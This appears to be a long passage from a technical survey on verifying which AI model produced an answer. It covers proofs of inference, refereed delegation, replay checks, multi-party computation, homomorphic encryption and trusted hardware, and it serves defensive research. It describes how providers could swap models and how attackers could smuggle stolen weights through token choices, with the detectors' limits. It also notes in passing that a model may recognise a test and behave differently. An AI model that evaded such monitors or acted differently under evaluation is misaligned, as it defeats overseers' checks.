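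Another limit is that the proof uses whole-number arithmetic, while services normally compute with floating-point numbers. The researchers converted a public version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights to whole-number arithmetic. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the whole-number and floating-point versions may choose different ones. FlashProve sends the answer first and proves it later by recomputing it on separate hardware, so an honest provider with floating-point servers would sometimes be unable to prove its own answer. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number model to everyone. Alternatively, the verifier could accept a few mismatches, but that would give a dishonest provider some room to alter answers.

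Greedy decoding also doesn't suit many chat services, which choose among likely tokens at random to vary their answers. Without a fixed source of randomness, a provider could pick any plausible token and claim it was chosen at random. A provider and a user could agree on a seed using the same method as Blum's coin flip, and the proof could then cover the random choices too, with some extra computation.

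If answers are proved after they are sent, users don't have to wait for the proof, but they may act on a tampered answer before the proof fails. A failed proof also can't undo the leak if an attacker has already used the answers to smuggle out secrets.

### A formally verified checker

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the two verifiers they supplied. One runs in Lean, and a machine-checked theorem guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so they wrote the second in C++ for everyday use.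 The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

Agreement on tests is weaker evidence than a theorem. The OpenVM bug, for instance, only did harm if someone constructed a malicious proof, and a test set can easily miss such a proof. A regulator could use the C++ verifier for routine work and the Lean verifier for disputed proofs.

The researchers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to compare those definitions with the paper and the code. Translating a paper into Lean can also uncover mistakes. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the proof company Succinct, reports that doing so exposed an overstated claim in one of the company's papers. The paper called a protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, but it was only statistically zero-knowledge,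 and only against an honest verifier.

None of FlashProve's prover is formally verified. This matters more to the company than to the verifier. Soundness has to hold against any prover, including a badly written one, but secrecy depends on the prover masking its data with fresh randomness. A bug in the masking could leak weights, just as reusing $r$ in Schnorr's protocol reveals the secret exponent.

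The label "formally verified" can also cover less than a buyer would assume. The Ethereum Foundation examined a verification of SP1 and found that it established the soundness of certain processor instructions. It assumed the correctness of, among other things, Lean's core program, its own translation of the official processor specification, and the machinery that connects the instructions. Lean has had bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked by exploiting a fault in a text-handling function. The core that checks proofs was sound, and the developers fixed the function.

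### Proving a million answers a day

Suppose a service handles a million 1,024-token requests a day, or about 11,850 tokens a second. At FlashProve's speed, proving every request would take about 108 H100s, while plain prefill takes the equivalent of one or two. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the proofs would cost about $7,800 a day, or 0.8 cents each. Checking all the proofs would take about 240 processor cores, and storing them would take nearly 19 terabytes a day.

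The provider could instead commit each day to a log of all its requests and answers, and an auditor could then ask for proofs of a random 1%. Producing those proofs takes about one H100. If the provider had used a different model for one request in a thousand, then by the formula for random checks, an auditor with 10,000 proofs would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing it.

The one H100 needed for these proofs does nearly as much computing as the prefill for the whole service. The size of the log hardly affects the chance of catching a swap, so a big service can check a smaller share of its requests. With 1,000 proofs a day, which take a tenth of one H100's time, an auditor would still have a more than 99.99% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model in 1% of requests.

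Random checks are of little use to someone who cares about one particular answer, and that person should buy a proof of that answer instead. The provider could also leave the swapped answers out of the log, so some customers have to check that the log includes their own exchanges.

### The same weights every time

A company could commit to a cheap model, keep its weights secret and sell it as the flagship, and every proof would pass. Unless someone has examined the weights, the proofs establish only that the same weights produced each answer, and the customer must still trust the company about what those weights are.

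The commitment becomes informative once someone links it to evidence about the model. An evaluator who tests a model before release can require proofs with its answers and publish the commitment $c$ next to the results. If the public service later supplies proofs for the same $c$, users know that the tested weights produced their answers. With such proofs, people could have checked whether the released o3 was the model that ARC Prize had tested, without relying on OpenAI's word.

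The same weights can still behave differently in public than they did under evaluation. The model may recognise a test, and the company may also change the hidden instructions that many services add to the user's question. These instructions are part of the input $x$, and a verifier who can't see them won't notice a change, so the statement should at least include a commitment to the instructions that the evaluator used.

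A valid proof can also be attached to the wrong request. Liao and colleagues took a generic proof of inference, packaged it for use on a blockchain, and swapped details of the service around it, such as the request or the numerical settings. The proof remained valid after all six kinds of swap. Their own system has the auditor check these details too, and it rejected every swap. Their proof does not cover the conversion of text into tokens, and they do not claim that the reward model is well trained or unbiased.

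If the weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment and examine the model behind it. But users of such a model have an option that takes much less computation than FlashProve. Merbaum and colleagues' protocol, Maverick (unrelated to Meta's model of that name), adds almost no work for the server. Using it, their two test machines ran the 400-billion-weight Llama 4, which neither could run alone, at 7 to 33 tokens a second. FlashProve's extra computation therefore makes most sense for closed models, or when the proof has to convince someone who took no part in the exchange.

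### Who would pay

Most of the people who want proofs are not the ones who would have to produce them. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, and Anthropic presents the work as "intermediate progress".

Customers of routing services have the simplest reason to want proof of which model produced an answer. These services pass each request to one of several models, and can profit by charging for an expensive model while using a cheap one. A router could offer random checks as a selling point, and a thousand proofs a day would cost little. But the router would need the model owner's cooperation, because only someone with the weights can produce the proofs.

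A software developer might pay for proofs of a few important answers. In an example from Anthropic's researchers, a developer claims that a frontier cybersecurity model has checked its code. The developer could go further and prove that the model spent at least a million tokens on a patch without finding a flaw. At 110 tokens a second, the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one H100, or less than $10 at the same rent. Buyers would need to see the prompts, since a prompt to ignore flaws would also produce a clean result. The 1,024-token limit is a bigger obstacle for now, because a model given only a small piece of the code will miss flaws that depend on the rest.

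AI companies could use proofs to detect an attacker who has altered answers on their servers. The company would both pay for the proofs and benefit from them, but because it has the weights, it can instead rerun a sample of requests on a second, well-guarded machine for about a seventieth of the cost. A proof is worth the extra cost if the attacker might control that machine too.

Proofs for reward models have a commercial use in which delay matters less. Liao and colleagues imagine a marketplace that pays workers for their written answers based on a reward model's scores. Without a proof, a worker who disputes a payment can't show that the provider used a cheaper model. A proof of which model was used could settle the dispute even if it arrived a few minutes later.

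Regulators could require providers to prove, at their own expense, that they serve only approved models. Some proposals to slow AI development would restrict companies' chips to inference. Proofs could then verify the work that companies declare, but they couldn't rule out undeclared training.

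## Checking by repeating the computation

The most obvious way to check a computation is to run it again and compare the results. Checking a language model's answer this way takes one prefill pass, while FlashProve's proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as a prefill pass. But a client able to repeat all the work would have little reason to hire someone else to do it, and two machines often get different results even when both run the computation correctly.

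### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they may round the result of an addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Let $a = 100{,}000{,}000$, $b = -100{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 1$. Then $(a + b) + c$ is 1. But $b + c$ is −99,999,999, which the computer rounds to −100,000,000, so $a + (b + c)$ is 0.

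Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits this sum into parts in a way that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. Although the model always took the highest-scoring token, it produced 80 different answers.

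Thinking Machines Lab also showed that software can remove much of this variation by adding numbers in the same order regardless of how busy the server is. A verifier with the same chip and program can then require its result to match exactly. If the chips differ, the parties must either make them all add in the same order or decide how large a difference in results to accept.

### Two providers and a referee

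Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed refereed delegation, which lets a client avoid most of the repeated work. The client gives the same task to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the client, works out which provider is wrong.

Suppose the task has a million steps, and the providers agree on the starting state but disagree on the final one. The referee asks each for a hash of its state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first half. After about 20 questions, the referee finds a step where the providers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee redoes only that step, which identifies at least one provider that gave a wrong result. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, build on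 this idea.

A training step changes every weight in the model, whereas a step of an ordinary program changes only a few numbers in memory. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training by searching first for the disputed training step and then for a single operation within it.

Hashing the full training state of a Llama model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, so hashing after every step would be slow. The providers instead save a limited number of checkpoints, say 20. In a run of 160,000 steps these are 8,000 steps apart. When a dispute arises, the referee compares the hashes and finds the first stretch that ends in disagreement. Both providers rerun those 8,000 steps and save 20 checkpoints within them, then do the same for a stretch of 400 steps and finally one of 20. That makes 8,420 repeated steps, or 5.3% of the run. With $N$ checkpoints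 per level, the share is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

With 100 checkpoints per level, it falls to about 1%, but storage for the 8-billion-weight model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

A training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee's computer. It consists of many operations, such as matrix products, in an order that the client has specified. For the disputed step, each provider lists a hash for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs. The Merkle root of this list has to equal the checkpoint hash that the provider gave earlier, so it can't invent a new version of events. The referee then looks at the first operation on which the lists differ:

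- If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks them to open the hash of the place it came from, which is either the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation. They have already agreed on that hash, so only one of them can open it to match.
- If they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output, the referee performs the operation.

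Only the last case requires any calculation beyond hashing. Arun and colleagues estimate that this case takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed to repeat the whole training step.

### Making every machine round alike

This procedure assumes that honest providers get identical results down to the last bit. Otherwise two honest providers with different chips would dispute each other's results, and the referee might rule against either of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations that always add in the same order. For each entry of a matrix product, the GPU adds the terms one after another, but it can still compute many entries at once because each is a separate sum.

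This leaves part of the GPU idle. According to the paper's introduction, large matrix products take under 30% longer, but its measurements show about 35% on a T4 GPU and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, RepOps added 58% to inference time and 67% to training time on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On the much smaller T4, it added 218% and 374%.

Two providers using RepOps on A100s would thus together do about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary training run. That is a modest amount of extra computing for an exact check, but RepOps so far handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Developers train large models with 16-bit or shorter numbers on thousands of GPUs, and the software would also have to combine the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues left that for later work.

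Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) dealt with rounding differently in a method called optimistic verifiable training. The trainer and the auditor both compute with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the small differences. Results close to a rounding boundary can still round in different directions. If the machines were rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

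According to Arun and colleagues, training the language model GPT-2 with this method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, which is less than with RepOps. But the record takes up 18 MB per training step for the version with 1.5 billion weights, or 1.8 terabytes for 100,000 steps. They also object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay small enough for the extra digits to hide.

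### When every provider cheats

The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need more than half of them to be honest.

The method gives no protection if all of them cheat. If they all return the same false result, no dispute arises and the referee checks nothing. If they return different false results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining false result.

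Adding providers helps only if they fail independently. If each of three providers had a 10% chance of cheating, independently of the others, all three would cheat on the same task about once in 1,000 tasks. But if they rent machines in the same data centre or run the same compromised software, the risk could be close to 10%. A lazy provider might also copy another's result, so the client should collect a hiding commitment to each provider's result before any provider opens its commitment.

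For advanced AI, the bigger obstacle may be finding a second provider. The provider needs the model's weights and, to check training, the training data too. Few developers would give these to another company, though a regulator with its own data centre could repeat the computation instead.

### Why the seed matters

A client with one trusted machine can use it to repeat a random sample of the work. This suits inference well because the machine can process a finished answer in a single prefill pass, which is typically several times faster than generating the answer.

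Because chat services usually pick tokens at random, a machine checking them without the same random numbers can test only whether the tokens were plausible. A provider can exploit this. Karvonen and colleagues took a coarsely rounded model and lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how random the token choices are, until its tokens looked as probable on average as the genuine model's. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing at telling the two models apart.

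If the provider has to use an agreed seed, there is almost always only one correct token. Many services add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "fish" have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the seed gives noise of −0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The totals are 1.8, 2.4 and 0.7, so the server should write "dog". If it writes "cat", the verifier records the gap of 0.6 between the two totals. Rounding can swap two tokens whose totals are nearly equal, but it rarely causes a gap that large. Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, caps the largest gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with that of machines known to run the model correctly.

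The tests covered two models with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion (Qwen3-30B-A3B). Honest machines usually agreed on 98% or more of the tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Rounding only the stored results of earlier attention steps to 8 bits is a subtler change that typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

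The standard test did not detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on the largest model, even after 10,000 tokens, when the honest comparison set mixed different GPU setups and false alarms were limited to 1%. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The smallest change a verifier can detect therefore depends on how much variation it allows.

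Some methods compare the model's internal values, which carry more information than its tokens. The earlier TOPLOC system has the provider send a compressed record of the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues instead use random combinations of the internal values, and could detect 4-bit rounding from two tokens. But such a record shows only that the right model processed the text. A provider could write any text itself, run the right model over it and send valid values. Doing so would save little computing, so the method works better against a provider cutting costs than against one that wants to alter answers.

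Token-DiFR can already check public services that run downloadable models, by requesting answers at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two providers matched what they advertised, while three differed more from the reference. At least two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference, so a large difference doesn't prove cheating. A small difference isn't conclusive either, because a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

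### Looking for stolen weights

Replay can also detect a hacked server that hides stolen data in the wording of its answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a separate machine logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server replays a random sample.

The developer has to trust that nobody has compromised the verification server or altered the log, and that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will replay. The attacker must also have no other way to send data out, such as encoding it in the timing of answers.

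Under these assumptions, Rinberg and colleagues can bound the leak without guessing the attacker's technique. If the verifier would accept any of $k$ tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most $\log_2 k$ bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the output, and they estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false-alarm rate below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in their list of contributions.

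As with other random checks, the sample can be small. If 1% of a service's 500 million daily messages carry stolen data, replaying a random 0.02% of the day's messages would cover about 1,000 of those.

A patient attacker might leave too little evidence in any one answer, so the verifier has to combine evidence over weeks or months. But repeating a test that has a small chance of a false alarm will eventually produce one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with a running score that works like a gambler's winnings.

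The score starts at 1. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The verifier might multiply the score by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after any other answer. For honest traffic, the average factor is at most $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If an attack raises the share of answers with such a mismatch to 40%, the score typically passes 200 after about 19 answers. In their system, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Half of that allows for the verifier having underestimated the honest rate.

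The gap must be wide because 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. In tests on four models, the method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. The classifier of Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous, missed all of these attacks and gave false alarms on all the honest traffic. But Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine the labels over time, so this tested only one way to use the classifier.

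An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught some of these attacks, but on one model they caught none within 250 answers. Such leaks may be too slow to steal a large model's weights, but a short secret could still get out. The limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration. If users start asking about different things, the developer might have to recalibrate.

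### Opening random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids both repeating the full computation and producing a full proof. The provider records every intermediate value of the forward pass and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The verifier already has a commitment to the weights.

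The verifier picks a random value in the output. The provider opens it, along with the values in the previous layer that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier checks the arithmetic. The verifier then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check, working back layer by layer to the input. Checking isolated values would work less well, because two similar models often compute almost the same thing in their early layers.

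For Llama-2-7B, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, while the zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof on the same computer. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The evidence was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB. It also reveals some of the weights and intermediate values, so the method is not zero-knowledge.

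The method gains this speed by accepting much weaker soundness. In experiments, it could distinguish the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, and several attempts to forge a matching record failed. But a provider could compute everything honestly except for one value in a layer of $N$ values, and checking a single random path would catch this with probability at most $1/N$. With $N = 4096$, the verifier would need nearly 19,000 paths for a 99% chance of catching it, or about 64 GB of evidence at 3.4 MB per path. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect language models against arbitrary cheating. They argue that a weak check is still useful if a provider cheats often or faces a heavy penalty if caught.

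### Choosing a check

| | Refereed delegation | Replay of a sample | Random paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | At least one more full run, plus slower arithmetic | One prefill pass per sampled answer | Milliseconds for the provider, megabytes of evidence |
| Main assumption | One provider is honest | The replaying machine is honest and the provider can't predict the sample | The provider swaps the whole model and doesn't make targeted changes |
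| Smallest deviation it catches | One wrong bit | Slightly coarser rounding, over hundreds or thousands of tokens | A different model; a single changed value only rarely |

Replay or random paths are enough for a customer who suspects a provider of using a cheaper model, because swapping the model changes nearly every value the provider computes. Refereed delegation is better for a long training run, where someone might profit from changing a single step.

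All three methods reveal at least part of the weights to another party. A developer that refuses this could run the machine that repeats the computation itself, but a regulator or customer would then have to trust that machine as well as the developer's claims.

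## Computing on secret data and trusted hardware

A developer and an auditor often want to know how a model scores on the auditor's test without revealing the model's weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. They could give the weights and questions to a third party they both trust. Cryptographers and chip designers have found ways to get the same score with less trust.

### Splitting secrets into shares

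Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their secrets without showing the secrets to each other. Many protocols begin by splitting each secret into additive shares. To share the number 42 among three servers, its owner picks two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 17 and 60, and chooses a third so that all three add up to 42 modulo 101. The third is 66, since $17 + 60 + 66 = 143$, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101. Each server gets one share. Any two shares are equally consistent with every possible secret, so two servers that pool their shares learn nothing about it.

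The servers can add secrets without sending each other messages. If another owner shares the number 30 as 50, 71 and 10, each server adds the two shares it holds, which gives 67, 30 and 76 modulo 101. These add up to 173, or 72 modulo 101, which is $42 + 30$. The servers can also multiply a secret by a public number without communicating.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because the product contains terms such as $17 \times 71$ and no server holds both numbers. In 1991 Donald Beaver proposed a solution that uses random numbers prepared in advance. The servers hold shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product, but none of them knows $a$ or $b$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$ to each other. These values say nothing about $x$ and $y$, because $a$ and $b$ are random. The product is then

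$$xy = ab + db + ea + de.$$

Since $d$ and $e$ are now public, each server can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. With $x = 42$, $y = 30$, $a = 12$ and $b = 5$, the right-hand side is $60 + 150 + 300 + 750 = 1260$, which equals $42 \times 30$ and is 48 modulo 101.

The servers can do all the multiplications in a matrix product with a single exchange of messages, but softmax and comparisons take many exchanges in sequence. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, point out that this reverses the usual pattern, in which matrix products take most of the time.

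In an audit, the developer would secret-share its weights between two servers, and the auditor would do the same with its questions. The servers would compute the answers, grade them and reveal only the score. The developer and the auditor can act as the two servers themselves, so they don't need a third party.

### What multi-party computation costs

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that run transformers on secret data. In PUMA, three servers take 164 seconds to produce each additional token from a Llama model with 7 billion weights. BumbleBee needs only two parties but takes 832 seconds per token.

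SIGMA is faster, at 38 seconds for a forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights, but it needs a dealer. The dealer is an extra party that prepares random material in advance and must not collude with either server. It must supply 419 GB of material for that one pass. The 38 seconds don't include sending this material, which would take about six minutes over a 9.4-gigabit network. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a similar system that is about a quarter faster than SIGMA and needs about a quarter less material, but its test used BERT-large, which has only about 340 million weights.

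The 13-billion-weight model dates from 2024, and no later system in the review ran a larger one without changing the conditions, for instance by encrypting only part of the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and more than two hours per token, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary inference. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, so they are reliable only as rough estimates.

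The published speeds also can't be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair that readers could compare directly. The systems in the other pairs differed in such factors as the number of parties, how closely the model matched the original, and whether the reported time included preparation.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The auditor encrypts its questions, the developer's server runs the model on them, and the auditor decrypts the answers. Unlike multi-party computation, this needs few messages and no second server.

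A toy version, far too small to be secure, shows how this is possible. The auditor's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit $m$, it picks random whole numbers $q$ and $r$ and computes

$$c = 1001q + 10r + m.$$

To decrypt, it divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder. With $q = 52$ and $r = 2$, the digit 3 becomes 52,075. With $q = 37$ and $r = 1$, the digit 2 becomes 37,049.

The server, which doesn't know the key, adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 89,124. The auditor divides this by 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 35, and reads 5, which is $3 + 2$. If the server multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 276 and the auditor reads 6.

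The term $10r$ is noise that makes the key hard to find, but it grows with each operation. The remainders for the two original numbers were 23 and 12, and the remainder for their product was 276. If the server multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be $276 \times 23 = 6{,}348$. This is larger than the key, so the division leaves 342 instead. The auditor reads the last digit, 2, instead of the correct 8 from $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$.

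In 2009 Craig Gentry found a method called bootstrapping that lets the computation continue past this limit. The server runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted number, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same number with less noise, and the server never sees the number itself. Because bootstrapping is slow, much of the research on encrypted language models is about how to do less of it.

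Most of these systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and computes on all of them at once. Its results are approximate. It can only add, multiply and shift, so developers replace softmax and similar functions with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range of inputs.

### Encrypted language models in 2026

Processing a prompt is the easier part. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in 85.3 seconds on one GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight. Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366.4 seconds on an H100 for the same number of tokens.

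This is fast enough for a short multiple-choice test, because the model needs only one pass per question to choose an answer. At the speed reported by You and colleagues, 1,000 questions of up to 128 tokens would take about a day on one GPU. Splitting the questions among eight GPUs could cut this to about three hours.

Written answers take much longer. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight GPUs, so a 500-token answer would take more than four and a half hours. The system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128.

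Results for a single GPU vary widely. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. A few months later, in *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Cachemir as a baseline and measured 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token, compared with 5.2 to 6.8 minutes for their own system. The two papers share three authors, so the second team seems unlikely to have misunderstood the method. However, it used its own software and estimated the total from the times of separate parts. A buyer should probably plan for minutes per token until somebody reproduces the lower figure.

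Most systems also need the client's help with every token. The client decrypts the scores, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) kept the whole loop on the server. Even with the small version of GPT-2, generating a token took 544 seconds on an H100, after 4,630 seconds to process the prompt.

Secret weights need separate protection because an encrypted result can reveal information about the numbers used to compute it. The server has to mask the result with extra noise before returning it. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public.

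### A secret computation can still be wrong

Encryption hides the question from the server, but it doesn't show what the server did with the question. In the toy example, the server could add 1 to the encrypted sum 89,124, and the auditor would read 6 instead of 5 with no sign of the change. Similarly, a developer could run the auditor's encrypted questions through a safer model than the one it sells. Fan and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover a server that departs from the protocol.

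Shares have the same weakness. If one server adds 1 to its share of 72, the result becomes 73. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that everyone follows the rules, and only 4 defend against parties who don't.

Even those defences guarantee only that the parties computed correctly on their inputs, and a developer could supply the wrong weights. To prevent this, the protocol would have to check the weights against a published commitment, which means hashing billions of numbers while keeping them secret. With homomorphic encryption, the server could attach a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed weights. But proving an ordinary forward pass already takes far more computing than running it, and encryption makes the computation to be proved thousands of times longer.

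Encryption does help with one integrity problem, because a provider that can't read its customers' questions can't pick out the test questions and use the genuine model only for those. This works only if ordinary customers encrypt their questions too, since otherwise the encrypted ones stand out. Customers can't do this on their own because, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, every one of these methods requires the provider to run the protocol.

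### Hardware that reports what it runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents secret from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. The processor can also report which code is running there. An audit of the kind that Schnabl and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. The processor loads a program into the protected area and hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
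2. The program creates a new pair of keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. The decryption key never leaves the protected area.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the encryption key with a secret key built into the hardware. The signed report is an attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. They also check that the measurement matches a program they have both inspected.
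5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the questions, and both send them to the program. Nothing else can decrypt them.
6. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a second attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

This gives evidence about which model ran, which encryption alone does not. But the measurement describes the program only as the processor loaded it. If a bug lets an attacker take control of the program with a specially written question, the attacker can change what the program does without changing the measurement.

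The test code also poses a risk to the developer, since the auditor may want to keep it secret and hostile code could try to leak the weights. Schnabl and colleagues run the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the program, and let it output only one combined result. If that result is a whole-number percentage, it has 101 possible values and can carry less than 7 bits, so stealing a useful part of a large model this way would take an impractically large number of audits.

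### Measured overheads

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design with a version of Llama 3.1 8B rounded to 4 bits, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Protected area, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
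| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The protection slowed the model by only about 10%, but the cost more than doubled because the protected version needed a larger machine. Most of the gap to the GPU comes from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the total cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their measured prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of the unprotected processor.

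The GPU ran the model at 16-bit precision, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy. An attested score of 51.4% is correct for the rounded model but would understate the original's accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the cost to about five times that of ordinary GPU inference.

Small devices can use the method too. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a language model that runs in the protected area of an Arm chip. With prompts of 512 tokens, users wait 13% to 19% longer for the first token.

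The best-known deployment is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of each software release in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A phone encrypts its request only for servers that attest to running software in the log. Apple therefore can't send one user's requests to a modified server without leaving a public record or subverting its own hardware. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, since it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service.

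### AI chips and very large models

Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, offer the same kind of protection under the name confidential computing. They can attest that the code is unaltered and that the expected model is loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research group FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current versions are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

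Weights of 2 terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100s, leaving no room for the computation. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, which reveal information about both the weights and the questions. The protection therefore has to cover every connection between chips, and each chip has to check the others' attestations. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation of the technology.

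### Who has the machine

Attestation moves trust from the developer to the hardware manufacturer. Anyone who has a chip's secret key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran, and the verifier could not detect the forgery because the signature would be valid. The verifier therefore has to trust the manufacturer not to keep copies of the keys or let them be stolen. In the Nitro prototype, the manufacturer is Amazon, which also runs the data centre.

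Verifiers must also trust anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers published attacks that used physical access and cheap equipment to defeat leading trusted hardware products. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to stop such attackers, and the new attacks suggest that encryption alone isn't enough. Scher and Thiergart had already warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state.

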